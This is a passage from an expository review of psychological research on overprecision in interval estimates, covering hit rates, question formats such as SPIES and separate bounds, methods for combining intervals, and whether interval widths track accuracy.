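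The students' hit rate was 49% on the familiar quantities, which is almost perfect calibration, and 29% on the unfamiliar ones. When the researchers warned other students that people are usually too confident, the hit rates were 54% and 38%. The students realised that they knew less about the unfamiliar quantities and gave wider intervals for them. Their upper bounds were on average 4.0 times their lower bounds, compared with 1.8 times for the familiar quantities, but the extra width was not enough to make up for their larger errors.

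### Writing down a best guess first

Block and Harper used their other five experiments to test a popular explanation for overconfident intervals. Tversky and Kahneman had suggested in 1974 that people start from a best guess, or anchor, and do not move far enough from it when they set their bounds. If so, making people state their best guess first should either change nothing or make them more overconfident.

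People's intervals missed less often when they first wrote down a best guess. In two experiments with 50% intervals for unfamiliar quantities, the hit rate was about 35% for people who gave only an interval and 46% for those who wrote down a guess first. In a later experiment with 90% intervals, the rates were 35% and 44%. People who were told to make a guess and keep it in mind, without writing it down, did no better than people who weren't told to make one. Seeing another participant's guess didn't help either, although it pulled people's intervals towards that guess.

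Block and Harper suggest that people who have to commit to a number notice how little they know. In the last experiment, some participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a ten-point scale. Ratings averaged 3.5 among those who had written down their own guess, 4.3 among those with no guess in front of them, and 5.1 among those who saw someone else's. These ratings fit the suggestion, but the experiments don't completely refute anchoring. People who kept a guess in mind may have done no better than the others because everyone starts from a private guess. Writing the guess down also closed only a small part of the gap, as the 90% intervals still had a hit rate of just 44%.

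When people in these experiments received no special instructions, their 50% intervals for unfamiliar quantities contained the truth 29% to 35% of the time. As a rough comparison, 90% intervals from different participants, on a slightly shorter list of questions, contained it about 35% of the time and were about equally wide. People who had to be 90% sure thus gave much the same answers as people who had to be 50% sure, just as Alpert and Raiffa's students had given similar answers for different extremes. The overprecision a researcher reports therefore depends heavily on the confidence level. In these experiments it was 15 to 21 percentage points at the 50% level and about 55 at the 90% level.

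The 90% level has since become the most common choice. McKenzie and colleagues put the usual hit rate at 30% to 60%, Haran at about 50%, and Moore and Healy at less than 50%. A hit rate between 30% and 50% is therefore not unusual for general-knowledge questions. Professionals answering questions about their own fields have often had hit rates of only 40% to 60%.

### How many misses could be bad luck

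Maya's 12 hits out of 20 were too few to put down to bad luck. For a well-calibrated person whose 90% intervals hit or miss independently of one another, the expected number of hits in 20 questions and its standard deviation (the typical distance from that number) are:

Expected hits = 20 × 0.9 = 18

Standard deviation = √(20 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 1.34

Someone who gets 10 hits is eight below the expected 18, or about six standard deviations. A well-calibrated person would do this badly only about seven times in a million, so bad luck is not a believable explanation. Smaller shortfalls are much harder to interpret. A well-calibrated person gets 16 hits or fewer about 13% of the time, and 16 is also the expected score for someone with a long-run hit rate of 80%. Twenty questions are therefore enough to detect the large errors common in this research, but not to distinguish a slightly overprecise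 person from a calibrated one.

The calculation fails if the questions are not independent. Imagine that all 20 questions ask for the populations of countries, and that the person believes the world has half as many people as it does. She could miss most of them because of this one mistake. If r is the average correlation between hits on any two questions, the standard deviation becomes:

√(20 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 + 19r))

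For twenty 90% intervals, if the correlation between hits on any two questions is r = 0.3, the standard deviation of the number of hits is about 3.5 rather than 1.34, and 10 hits is only 2.3 standard deviations below the expected 18. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argued that people who get no feedback should expect to be well calibrated only on questions they regard as independent. They concluded that efforts to train people in calibration may be misplaced.

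Adding participants doesn't rule out the possibility that a few unlucky questions produced a high miss rate. The 46% miss rate for Alpert and Raiffa's 98% intervals comes from 880 judgments, but those judgments concern only ten quantities. If most of the students had the same wrong idea about egg production, they would have missed for the same reason. Asking more questions on more varied topics is a better safeguard. Hession and McCarthy's students estimated 55 quantities and missed 47% of the time with their 98% intervals, so a few unlucky questions are not a plausible explanation for miss rates this high.

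### Unfair questions and misplaced intervals

A researcher can also lower hit rates by choosing questions that mislead people. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that a short list might contain too many "deceptive" items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, on which nobody can be perfectly calibrated. Juslin and colleagues later made the same objection about two-option questions in general.

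For intervals, the objection applies to deceptive questions but not to hard ones. Someone who knows she has no idea how many people live in Mongolia can give a very wide interval that contains the answer, but a deceptive question makes her think she does know. Question selection probably explains part of the difference between studies, but it can't easily explain Brown's results, since his participants had the past figures in front of them and their intervals still missed 42% of the time.

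Hit rates can also hide overprecision. Maya's trick of answering "between 0 and 10" on nine quizzes out of ten was an extreme case, but milder versions are harder to notice. Suppose a person gives absurdly wide intervals on half of 20 questions and gets all ten right, but gives the usual narrow intervals on the other ten and gets four right. Her 70% hit rate looks much better than average, but she is as overprecise as anyone else whenever she gives an informative answer. McKenzie and colleagues point out that usefulness matters too. If a house sells for $525,000, many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 over one of $200,000 to $800,000, even though only the wider one contains the price.

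Intervals can miss too often because they are too narrow or because they are in the wrong place, and a low hit rate alone does not show which. Suppose a woman's guesses are too high as often as they are too low, and her errors follow a normal distribution. If her 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be, 59% will contain the truth, and she needs to widen them. A man whose errors vary just as much gives intervals twice as wide as hers, but their midpoints are too high on average, by 86% of the distance from midpoint to bound. His hit rate is also 59%, but he needs better estimates rather than wider intervals. Both are overprecise, because they claimed 90% confidence.

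If narrowness is the only problem, then by the same calculation a person with a 50% hit rate would have to make her 90% intervals about 2.4 times as wide, and a person with a 30% hit rate about 4.3 times as wide. But width and placement often change together. McKenzie and colleagues found that when people answered questions about their own field, the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth but the intervals were narrower, so their hit rates were about the same as for topics they knew less about.

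## How the form of the question changes the result

In experiments, people often give different answers when equivalent questions are worded differently. For example, a researcher can ask someone for a range that she is 80% sure contains the length of the Nile, with equal chances that the true length is below or above it. The researcher can also ask for one length that she is 90% sure is too short and another that she is 90% sure is too long. If she answers both questions from the same subjective probability distribution, the two lengths will be the ends of the range, and the researcher will find the same amount of overprecision with either question.

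### One range or two separate bounds

Soll and Klayman (2004) compared two ways of asking for an 80% interval. For a question about when an event happened, some participants gave a single range of dates that they were 80% sure contained the true one. Others answered two separate questions, giving one date that they were 90% sure was too early and another that they were 90% sure was too late. Each date leaves a 10% chance of a miss, so together they also form an 80% interval.

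The single ranges contained the truth about 39% of the time, and the intervals made from separate bounds about 57%. If errors follow a normal distribution and only width changed, the intervals from separate bounds were about 1.5 times as wide as the single ranges, and would have to be 1.6 times their actual width to contain the truth 80% of the time. Asking for a midpoint as well, a value that the truth was equally likely to be above or below, also gave better calibration than asking for a single range.

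Soll and Klayman suggest that people who consider each bound separately search their memory more than once and find more varied evidence. In line with this, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found wider intervals when one group gave only lower bounds and another only upper bounds.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, found no such advantage among the 103 people who predicted Pittsburgh's temperature. Each person gave a 90% range and, separately, a lower and an upper bound, with a 5% chance that the temperature would fall beyond each bound. The separate bounds were 33°F apart on average and the ranges were 24°F wide, but each method captured the actual temperature 74% of the time. Eight people whose bounds were very far apart account for some of the extra width. The experiment also asked about only one quantity, and people's answers to one question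 may have influenced their answers to the next.

### Judging an interval instead of producing one

In interval evaluation, the researcher shows people an interval and asks for the probability that it contains the true value. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) compared interval production with probability judgments and found much more overconfidence when people produced intervals. But their probability questions concerned only one side of a distribution, such as whether Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants, while the true value can fall above or below an interval.

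Hansson, Juslin and Winman removed this difference in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003). Twenty students each produced 120 intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Another 20 students each received the intervals of one student from the first group and gave the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each interval contained the true population.

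Both groups dealt with the same intervals, so they had the same hit rate and could differ only in confidence. Suppose one student's 75% intervals contain the truth 45% of the time. That student is overprecise by 30 percentage points. If another student judges the same intervals to have, on average, a 55% chance of containing the truth, that student is overprecise by only 10 points.

The students who evaluated intervals were overprecise by about 10 points, significantly less than those who produced them. Hansson and colleagues had predicted a gap from a model in which people rely on a small sample of remembered cases. Judging 120 intervals did not teach the evaluators to produce better ones. When they then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they were about as overprecise as the other group.

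Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, reported two further experiments in which evaluation almost abolished the overconfidence that people showed when producing the same intervals. Evaluation alone doesn't help somebody who needs a 90% interval, however, because it only attaches a probability to an interval that already exists. Winman and colleagues therefore developed a procedure that adjusts the interval step by step:

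1. A computer shows an interval around some starting value, for example 5,000 to 7,000 kilometres for the Nile.
2. The person gives the probability that it contains the truth, say 60%.
3. If this is below the target of 90%, the computer shows a wider interval. If it is above the target, the computer shows a narrower one.
4. The person judges the new interval, and the process continues until her probability matches the target.

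The final intervals were less overprecise than those people produced directly. But Haran and colleagues note that people went back to their usual narrow intervals when they next answered in another format.

*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool in which people make a series of relative choices instead of direct estimates. The tool then builds a range from all the values those choices have not ruled out. In four experiments on perception, general knowledge and forecasting, it greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods in which people state values directly. People's best guesses were also more accurate.

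### Letting experts choose the confidence level

Risk analysts often rely on experts' interval estimates when data are scarce. Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a four-step procedure for producing them. The expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then says how confident she is that the interval contains the truth, instead of being assigned a confidence level in advance.

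Different experts choose different confidence levels, so analysts have to rescale the intervals before comparing them. A common method stretches or shrinks each side in proportion:

New lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

New upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

B is the best guess, L and U are the original lower and upper limits, C is the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them, and S is the confidence level the analyst wants. Suppose an ecologist thinks that a species of frog lives in 40% of the ponds in a region, and is 60% confident that the true figure is between 30% and 60%. For an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives new limits of about 27% and 67%.

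Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues ran three studies, each with 21 to 34 experts, who estimated rates of infectious disease or numbers of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, the experts' 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, so they were overprecise by 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). Most earlier research found much greater overprecision, but it used different people and questions.

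Two of the studies compared the four-step procedure with one in which people were asked for the same three estimates, but with the confidence level fixed beforehand. The four-step procedure did better by 0.61 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or almost nothing.

In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Mandel, Collins and colleagues used a version of the procedure with members of the public. Many protocols for questioning experts ask for the best guess after the limits, to avoid anchoring. The researchers tested this by asking some participants for their best guess first and others for it last. All the answers were percentages, such as the share of a person's bones that are in the head or the share of survey respondents who had petted a cat in the past three days.

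The order made no significant difference to the width of the intervals, people's confidence in them or their hit rates, or, in eight of nine tests, to the accuracy of the best guesses. After rescaling to 80%, the intervals in the three experiments contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time. These hit rates are close to the experts', but a wide interval could more easily contain the truth on these questions. Before rescaling, the average interval covered about 42 of the 100 possible percentage points.

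The rescaling formula is an approximation, and it can lower the hit rate of a well-calibrated person. If uncertainty follows a normal distribution, using the formula to stretch a calibrated 50% interval to 80% gives an interval that contains the truth only 72% of the time. But participants were about 74% confident on average, and an interval stretched from that level falls only about two points short of 80%, so most of the participants' shortfall must have another cause.

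The results differ from those of Block and Harper, whose participants had better hit rates if they wrote down a best guess before giving an interval. Soll and Klayman, like Mandel and colleagues, found that the position of the middle estimate didn't matter. One possible reason is that after the first question or two, participants knew they would have to give a best guess every time, so even those who wrote it last may have had one in mind. Mandel and colleagues also excluded many people for inattention or inconsistent answers, and analysed only 154 of the 545 who completed their last experiment.

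### Spreading probability over every possible value

Haran and colleagues proposed a method called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES). It works like Moore and Healy's sliders for quiz scores, except that people give a probability for each bin, or range of values, and the bins together cover every possible value. A computer then calculates an interval from the answers.

Suppose someone in Pittsburgh gives these probabilities for the high temperature a month later:

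| Temperature (°F) | 40–49 | 50–59 | 60–69 | 70–79 | 80–89 | 90–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

The computer finds her 90% interval by starting with the most probable bin, 60–69, and repeatedly adding the more probable neighbouring bin. Adding 70–79 and then 50–59 brings the total to 85%. The next bin, 80–89, holds 8%, so the computer takes only five eighths of it to reach 90%, and the interval runs from 50°F to about 86°F. The same answers also give an 80% interval, from 52.5°F to 80°F.

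Haran and colleagues compared the method with ordinary 90% intervals in three experiments.

| Quantity | Participants | Hit rate of ordinary intervals | Hit rate of SPIES intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

SPIES did better each time, but it brought people close to 90% only in the first experiment. The very low figure for Washington comes from only 24 people, seven of whom gave an interval that contained the temperature. The questions about presidents are a stronger test because they cover 16 quantities, and the SPIES intervals for them were still overprecise by 13 points.

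SPIES mainly widened people's intervals, which averaged 36 years for the presidents instead of 18. The midpoints of these intervals were not significantly closer to the truth than those of ordinary intervals. Some of the width comes from the bins. Somebody who is certain that Truman was first elected in 1948 can only put 100% on the 1940s, so her interval spans about a decade even though she would have named a single year. In the Washington experiment, people given 20 bins put some probability on more of them than people given ten, but their intervals were still narrower.

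Haran and colleagues thought that SPIES made people consider values they would otherwise have overlooked. As evidence, they noted that people who used SPIES for the first eight presidents later gave wider ordinary intervals (21 years on average) than people who started with ordinary intervals (16 years).

Hu and Simmons challenged this interpretation in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023). People shown a row of bins may feel they should put some probability in most of them, even those they consider impossible. A few percentage points in the outer bins would then widen the calculated interval without any change in what people believe.

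To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence with the same questions. In one of their ten experiments, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. One group then spread probabilities over eight bins, another gave a 90% interval, and a third did neither. Everyone then gave the probability that their prediction was within five points of the actual score, and decided whether to bet a 20-cent bonus on it.

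The fans gave an average probability of 60.5%, but only 37.7% of the predictions were that close. Those who had filled in the bins gave probabilities 4.3 percentage points higher than those who had done neither task. They were also slightly more willing to bet, though that difference could be due to chance. Across the nine experiments with such a comparison group, filling in bins usually made people a little more confident and never made them significantly less so, although Hu and Simmons had expected it to reduce confidence.

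Two experiments on basketball scores suggest why. People who only ticked the bins that might contain the score became no more confident than people who did nothing. Those who also gave the bins probabilities generally became about five percentage points more confident. Most participants in Hu and Simmons's research put more than half of the probability on the three bins nearest their own prediction, and seeing this may have convinced them that it was right.

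More than 60% of the people who did both tasks gave some probability to bins they had left unticked a page earlier. Hu and Simmons see this as a sign that people feel obliged to use the bins. The evidence is not conclusive, because a person may leave a bin unticked if she thinks that outcome has only a 1% chance.

In most of the experiments where Hu and Simmons could compare the two methods, the bins again gave wider intervals than a direct request did. A planner who needs an interval that contains the truth may therefore still do better with SPIES. But a wider interval doesn't show that filling in the bins made the person less confident. Hu and Simmons also failed to replicate the lasting effect on ordinary intervals. Their participants were not experts, and the effect on confidence shrank over successive predictions, so experienced forecasters might respond differently.

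### Combining several people's intervals

Another approach keeps the question the same and combines several people's answers. Suppose three people estimate the length of the Nile, which is about 6,650 kilometres, with intervals of 2,000 to 4,000, 5,000 to 6,000, and 6,500 to 8,000. Averaging the lower bounds and averaging the upper bounds gives an interval of 4,500 to 6,000, which misses the true length. Taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound, a method called enveloping, gives 2,000 to 8,000, which contains the true length but is too wide to be very informative.

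An averaged interval is exactly as wide as the average individual interval, so averaging can improve an interval's position but can't correct intervals that are much too narrow. An envelope can only widen as more people join the group, and with enough people it will be too wide.

Gaba and colleagues (2014) found both problems when they combined 90% intervals from 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm. With groups of 20, the envelopes contained the truth almost every time, but the averaged intervals were still overprecise. The same happened with 90% intervals that Glaser and colleagues (2013) had collected from bank traders and finance students. Individually, those intervals contained the truth only 33% of the time on general knowledge and 22% on economics and finance.

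A compromise is to take the lower quartile of the lower bounds (the value that a quarter of them fall below) and the upper quartile of the upper bounds. When researchers combined Soll and Klayman's 80% intervals this way, groups of eight had a hit rate of 81.5%. The hit rate of averaged intervals from the same data never exceeded 65%.

The quartile method overcorrects when people are only slightly overprecise. Budescu and Du (2007) asked 63 business students to forecast stock prices, and their individual 90% intervals contained the actual price 82% of the time. With groups of four or more, the quartile method raised that rate above 90%, and taking the median of each bound worked best. Choosing the right method therefore requires knowing how overprecise the group is, which usually means first asking it questions with known answers.

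In a reply printed in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron doubted that any mathematical method would consistently fix people's intervals. He thought some psychological manipulations might help a lot, but said he didn't know the research very well. The results for combined intervals support his doubt about mathematical methods.

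### Whether the overprecision is in the belief or the answer

If a person has a definite probability distribution, only one 80% interval leaves a 10% chance of a miss on each side. So when single ranges contain the truth 39% of the time and separate bounds 57%, at least one of the two questions doesn't accurately measure what people believe. Part of the overprecision found with single ranges may reflect how people answer rather than how sure they are.

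The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern draw the stronger conclusion that people don't understand the request for a 90% interval and are closer to 60% confident in the intervals they give. They describe an experiment in which people estimated how many of their own 90% intervals were correct. People who were 90% confident in each interval should have answered nine out of ten, but the average answer was six. If Dorst and Mandelkern are right, someone with a hit rate of 50% is overprecise by about 10 percentage points, not 40.

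But the estimate of six out of ten also depends on how the question was asked, and it isn't necessarily closer to what people believed when they gave each interval. A person can feel sure of each answer as she gives it and still know that she usually gets several wrong.

Misunderstanding also can't explain the football fans' overconfidence. They only had to say how likely the score was to fall within five points of their prediction, which is interval evaluation, so they didn't have to produce an interval for an unfamiliar confidence level. They were still overprecise by 23 percentage points. Hansson and colleagues found a much smaller error with interval evaluation, perhaps because their students were judging other people's intervals, which may be easier to doubt than an interval built around your own best guess.

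People can look overprecise or underprecise depending on the confidence level they are asked to use. As Mandel and colleagues note, Budescu and Du found that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide.

One way to test which answers reflect people's beliefs is to see which predict their behaviour. In the football experiment, Hu and Simmons found that fans who expressed more confidence in their predictions were more willing to bet on them (a correlation of .28). The width of the 90% intervals that fans stated directly was almost uncorrelated with betting (−.05), and the width of those calculated from the bins was only weakly correlated with it (−.11). The confidence questions had an advantage in this comparison because they asked about the same five-point margin as the bet. Even so, if a narrow interval expresses certainty, fans who gave narrow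 intervals should have been noticeably more willing to bet, and they were not.

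## Whether interval widths follow accuracy

The widths of the football fans' intervals hardly predicted their bets, but may still have been related to their accuracy. Intervals can be too narrow overall and still be wider for the less accurate estimates. Suppose a woman estimates the lengths of 20 rivers, and each of her 90% intervals is a quarter as wide as it should be. If her errors follow a normal distribution, only about 32% of her intervals will contain the truth. But her widest intervals are for the rivers she knows least about, so a reader can tell which estimates to trust least. A man who gives every river an interval of 4,000 kilometres may have a hit rate of 90%, but his widths don't help the reader tell which estimates are less reliable. Either of them might also give the same intervals when a researcher asks for 50% confidence instead of 90%.

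In experiments, people usually give wider intervals where they make larger errors. They widen them much less when asked for more confidence, and their intervals are too narrow on average.

### Wider intervals for larger errors

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, gave three groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 questions on subjects such as history, geography, business and sport. For each question, the first group chose one of several printed scales and marked one interval on it, as if answering a friend in conversation. For the date of the first transatlantic flight, the coarsest scale was a single interval covering the whole range of dates, and finer ones were divided into centuries, half-centuries, decades and five-year periods. People could also write an exact year. The second group gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus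 error.

For each person, the researchers correlated the width of the intervals with the size of the errors, measured from the best guess or the middle of the interval. They used logarithms so that a doubling counts the same for small and large quantities.

| Method | Hit rate | Average correlation between width and error |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scales | 55% | .82 |
| 95% interval | 43% | .76 |
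| Best guess, plus or minus an error | 45% | .71 |

These correlations are very high, but the mixture of questions probably inflates them. Estimates of Mount Everest's height in feet can be wrong by thousands, while estimates of an invention's date are usually wrong by decades, so anyone would give a numerically wider interval for the mountain.

Interval widths can correlate with errors even when a person has no idea which of her answers are good. Suppose she always gives an interval of plus or minus 5% of the quantity, and her percentage errors have the same spread on every question. If the quantities typically differ from the middle of the list by a factor of four, the widths of her intervals will still have a correlation of about .78 with the sizes of her errors, because both grow with the quantity.

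The printed scales are better evidence, because the researchers drew them separately for each question. For each scale, the next table compares people's hit rate when they chose it with the hit rate they would have had if they had used it for every question.

| Scale | Hit rate when people chose it | Hit rate if they had always used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (coarsest) | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 51% | 67% |
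| 3 | 37% | 43% |
| 4 | 46% | 24% |
| 5 | 55% | 13% |
| 6 (most precise) | 56% | 5% |

People saved precise answers for questions they knew something about and used coarse ones for the rest. When they gave the most precise kind of answer, they were right 56% of the time, but precise answers to every question would have been right only 5% of the time. The two columns would be similar if people had chosen scales without regard to how much they knew. The 5% is probably somewhat too low, since the best guess of a person who marked a whole century was the middle of that century, but the gap is far too large for this to explain.

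Moore and Healy avoided the problem of mixed units because every answer in their experiment was a quiz score from 0 to 10. After students took a quiz but before they marked it, the width of their 90% ranges correlated at .54 with their errors about their own scores and at .23 with their errors about the other person's score.

With a correlation of .54, the widths students chose for their own scores were quite informative about the size of their errors. Even a person who always chose exactly the right width would have a correlation well below 1, because somebody who is very unsure, and rightly gives a wide interval, sometimes guesses correctly by luck. If the right widths had a standard deviation half as large as their average, and errors were normally distributed, that person's correlation would be about .51. The lower correlation for other people's scores could mean that students had little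 sense of when they were misjudging others, or that the right width for these judgments varied little from quiz to quiz.

Some of the .54 correlation comes from differences between easy and hard quizzes, because students made smaller errors on the easy ones. But the relation also appeared among quizzes of similar difficulty. Students who gave wider ranges underestimated their own scores more on easy quizzes (correlation .45) and overestimated them more on hard quizzes (.47). Moore and Healy had predicted this, since in their model people who know less about their own performance rely more on their prior expectations.

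The limits of the scale could produce part of the same pattern. A student who scored 9 and spreads her probabilities evenly from 4 to 10 gives a mean estimate of 7, because no score above 10 can balance the low ones. She underestimates her score by two points just because her distribution is wide. Questions whose answers have no natural limits would be a better test.

People can widen their intervals for harder questions and still not widen them enough. Like Block and Harper's students with unfamiliar quantities, they may know which questions they answer less accurately without knowing how much less accurate they are.

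Yaniv and Foster suggest reading an interval as a prediction of how large the error will be, instead of as a range that almost certainly contains the truth. On the printed scales, 80% of answers had a midpoint within about one and a half interval widths of the true value. So if a person says something happened in a certain decade, the middle of that decade is usually within 15 years of the true date. Errors of more than ten widths, or a century in the decade example, occurred in only 1.8% of answers, compared with 5.5% of the 95% intervals.

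### Wider intervals for more confidence

To be more certain of including the truth, a person has to give a wider interval. How much wider depends on the shape of her subjective probability distribution. For a normal distribution, the widths are:

| Confidence level | Width compared with a 50% interval |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 2.9 |
| 99% | 3.8 |

Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that people hardly widened their intervals when asked for more confidence. This held across five experiments on general knowledge, which expressed confidence levels in both numbers and words. People were therefore very overprecise when asked for 90% confidence, but less so when asked for 50% or allowed to choose an interval without any confidence level.

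In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Teigen and Jørgensen asked people to give 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain, and then to estimate how often their intervals would contain the true value. Participants gave estimates below 90%. Some groups estimated 50% or less, and their actual hit rates were even lower. Teigen and Jørgensen concluded that an interval's width and a person's confidence in it have different causes, so researchers can't treat them as measures of the same uncertainty.

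People gave wider intervals when asked for "improbable" high and low values than when asked for values that would include the truth. Such wording doesn't always help much, as Alpert and Raiffa found when they asked for "astonishingly" high and low values.

The three groups in Yaniv and Foster's research showed the same insensitivity. Each person's median interval width, averaged within groups, was 11.4 for people who chose a scale as they would in conversation, 12.9 for those who gave a plus-or-minus error, and 13.2 for those who gave 95% intervals. These differences were not statistically significant. The conversational intervals contained the truth about half the time, so the 95% intervals should have been nearly three times as wide, but they were only 1.2 times as wide. The printed scales gave the first group some information about the range of possible answers, but the plus-or-minus group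 had no scales and still gave intervals almost as wide as the 95% ones.

Dorst and Mandelkern cite another study in which 99% intervals were statistically indistinguishable in width from 75% intervals. If one person gave identical intervals at both levels, she would have to put 24% of her probability right at the edges of the interval and almost none just beyond them. Someone who is unsure how long the Nile is has no reason to believe that. More likely, the intervals don't represent the confidence levels the researchers asked for.

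Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, tested this more directly by measuring how confident people felt in the intervals they had given. This confidence did not change with the confidence level the researchers requested, but it varied widely between people, which the usual measure of overprecision ignores. Suppose two people are asked for 90% intervals and each has a hit rate of 45%. By the usual measure, both are overprecise by 45 percentage points. But if one felt 50% sure of her intervals and the other felt 85% sure, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 5 and 40 points respectively.

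In some experiments, people adjust their intervals to the confidence level. Budescu and Du (2007), in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, asked the same people for a median and for 50%, 70% and 90% intervals for the future prices of randomly chosen stocks. The answers were internally consistent and in most cases only slightly miscalibrated. Mandel and colleagues describe 90% intervals that were too narrow and 50% intervals that were too wide, which means that the participants gave wider intervals for higher confidence levels, but the widths differed less than they should have.

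McKenzie and colleagues describe a similar pattern among professional auditors, whom Tomassini and colleagues (1982) asked about account balances in financial statements. The auditors were underprecise at the 50% and 80% levels but slightly overprecise at the 98% level, where their hit rate was 93%. They had detailed training and could revise their answers, so their good calibration may not come from their experience as auditors.

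The studies probably differ because only some make each person think about more than one confidence level. Someone who gives both a 50% and a 90% interval for the same stock can see that the 90% interval must be wider, but someone who gives only 90% intervals has nothing to compare them with. The hit rates from three experiments fit this explanation. If errors follow a normal distribution, a researcher can use the hit rates at two levels to calculate how much wider the intervals at the higher level were, then compare this with how much wider they should have been.

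| Participants | Levels | Hit rates | Widening implied by the hit rates | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa's students, each giving both levels | 50% and 98% | 33% and 54% | 1.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Budescu and Du's students, each giving both levels | 70% and 90% | about 70% and 82% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Block and Harper's students, a different group for each level | 50% and 90% | 29–35% and about 35% | 1.0 to 1.2 times | 2.4 times |

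The people who gave intervals at both confidence levels widened them by roughly half as much as they should have, and the separate groups hardly differed. These figures are rough because errors on general-knowledge questions include more very large misses than a normal distribution would produce. The experiments also differ in their questions and participants. A proper test would randomly assign people to give intervals at either one confidence level or several for the same quantities.

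Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't show that giving several intervals makes people express what they believe. They may just know that a 90% interval should be wider than a 70% one, and add something to each side. Budescu and Du's results are some evidence against this. They also asked people directly for the probability that each stock would reach a certain price, and calculated the same probability from each person's intervals. When they measured miscalibration the same way for both, they found no evidence that either method was worse. For these forecasts, the intervals seem to have expressed uncertainty about as well as direct probability estimates did.

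### Intervals that are too narrow on average

A person can have a low hit rate even if her intervals are the right width on average. Her widths might vary at random, so that they are too wide for some questions and too narrow for others. This lowers her hit rate because a 90% interval that is much too wide is at most 10 percentage points more likely to contain the truth, while one that is much too narrow can be up to 90 points less likely to.

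If errors follow a normal distribution, an interval must extend 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the estimate to contain the truth 90% of the time. If a person cuts all her intervals to 40% of this width, they extend only 0.66 standard deviations on either side and contain the truth 49% of the time.

Suppose another person makes half of his intervals 50% too narrow and the other half 50% too wide, regardless of what he knows. The narrow intervals contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, so his overall hit rate is 79%. He would be overprecise by 11 percentage points even though his average width is exactly right.

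Random variation in interval width would have to be extreme to reduce the hit rate to the levels that researchers usually find. If half of a person's intervals were single points and the other half were twice the proper width, the average width would be right and the hit rate would be about 50%. People do not answer like this in experiments, but random variation could account for part of their overprecision. Researchers therefore need a way to separate its effect from that of intervals that are too narrow on average.

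Soll and Klayman did this by comparing the error that people's intervals implied with the error they made. Their participants gave 80% intervals. For a normal distribution, an 80% interval is 2.56 standard deviations wide, and the average distance between the true value and the middle is 0.80 standard deviations. An 80% interval therefore implies:

Expected error = 0.31 × width

The ratio of the two averages shows whether the intervals are wide enough:

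Width ratio = average expected error ÷ average actual error

Suppose a person's 80% intervals for historical dates are 50 years wide on average, which implies an average error of about 16 years. If the midpoints of her intervals are actually 39 years from the true dates on average, her ratio is 0.4, so her intervals are only 40% as wide as they need to be. The man with the randomly varying widths would have a ratio of 1, because the ratio depends on his average width. His low hit rate would have to come from the variation.

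Using this comparison, Soll and Klayman found that variation in people's interval widths contributed to overprecision, but that the main cause was intervals that were systematically too narrow. Some were only 40% as wide as good calibration required, which is enough to reduce the hit rate of 80% intervals to 39% even without random variation in width. Overprecision also differed considerably between topics, between men and women, and between ways of asking, such as asking for a single range or for each bound separately.

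The ratio also has limits. The researcher has to assume a shape for people's distributions to turn a width into an expected error, and a few very large errors can dominate the average. Like a low hit rate, the ratio doesn't show whether intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

Yaniv and Foster's data on 95% intervals show how much very large errors matter. They calculated the factor by which each person would have had to widen all their intervals to reach a 95% hit rate. The lowest was 5 and the median was 17. If errors had been normally distributed, people with a 43% hit rate would have needed intervals only about 3.5 times as wide.

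The difference comes from a small number of answers that were extremely wrong. With 42 questions, a 95% hit rate allows only two misses, so a person has to widen every interval by the factor needed to cover the truth on her third-worst answer. Yaniv and Foster give the example of somebody who thinks the United States has between 200 and 260 million people. Making this interval five times as wide gives 80 to 380 million, while making it 17 times as wide gives an absurd range of minus 280 million to 740 million.

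People usually gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, but they did not recognise the few questions on which they were extremely wrong. A person who did recognise them could widen only those intervals, so the factor of 17 is also evidence about how well widths follow errors.

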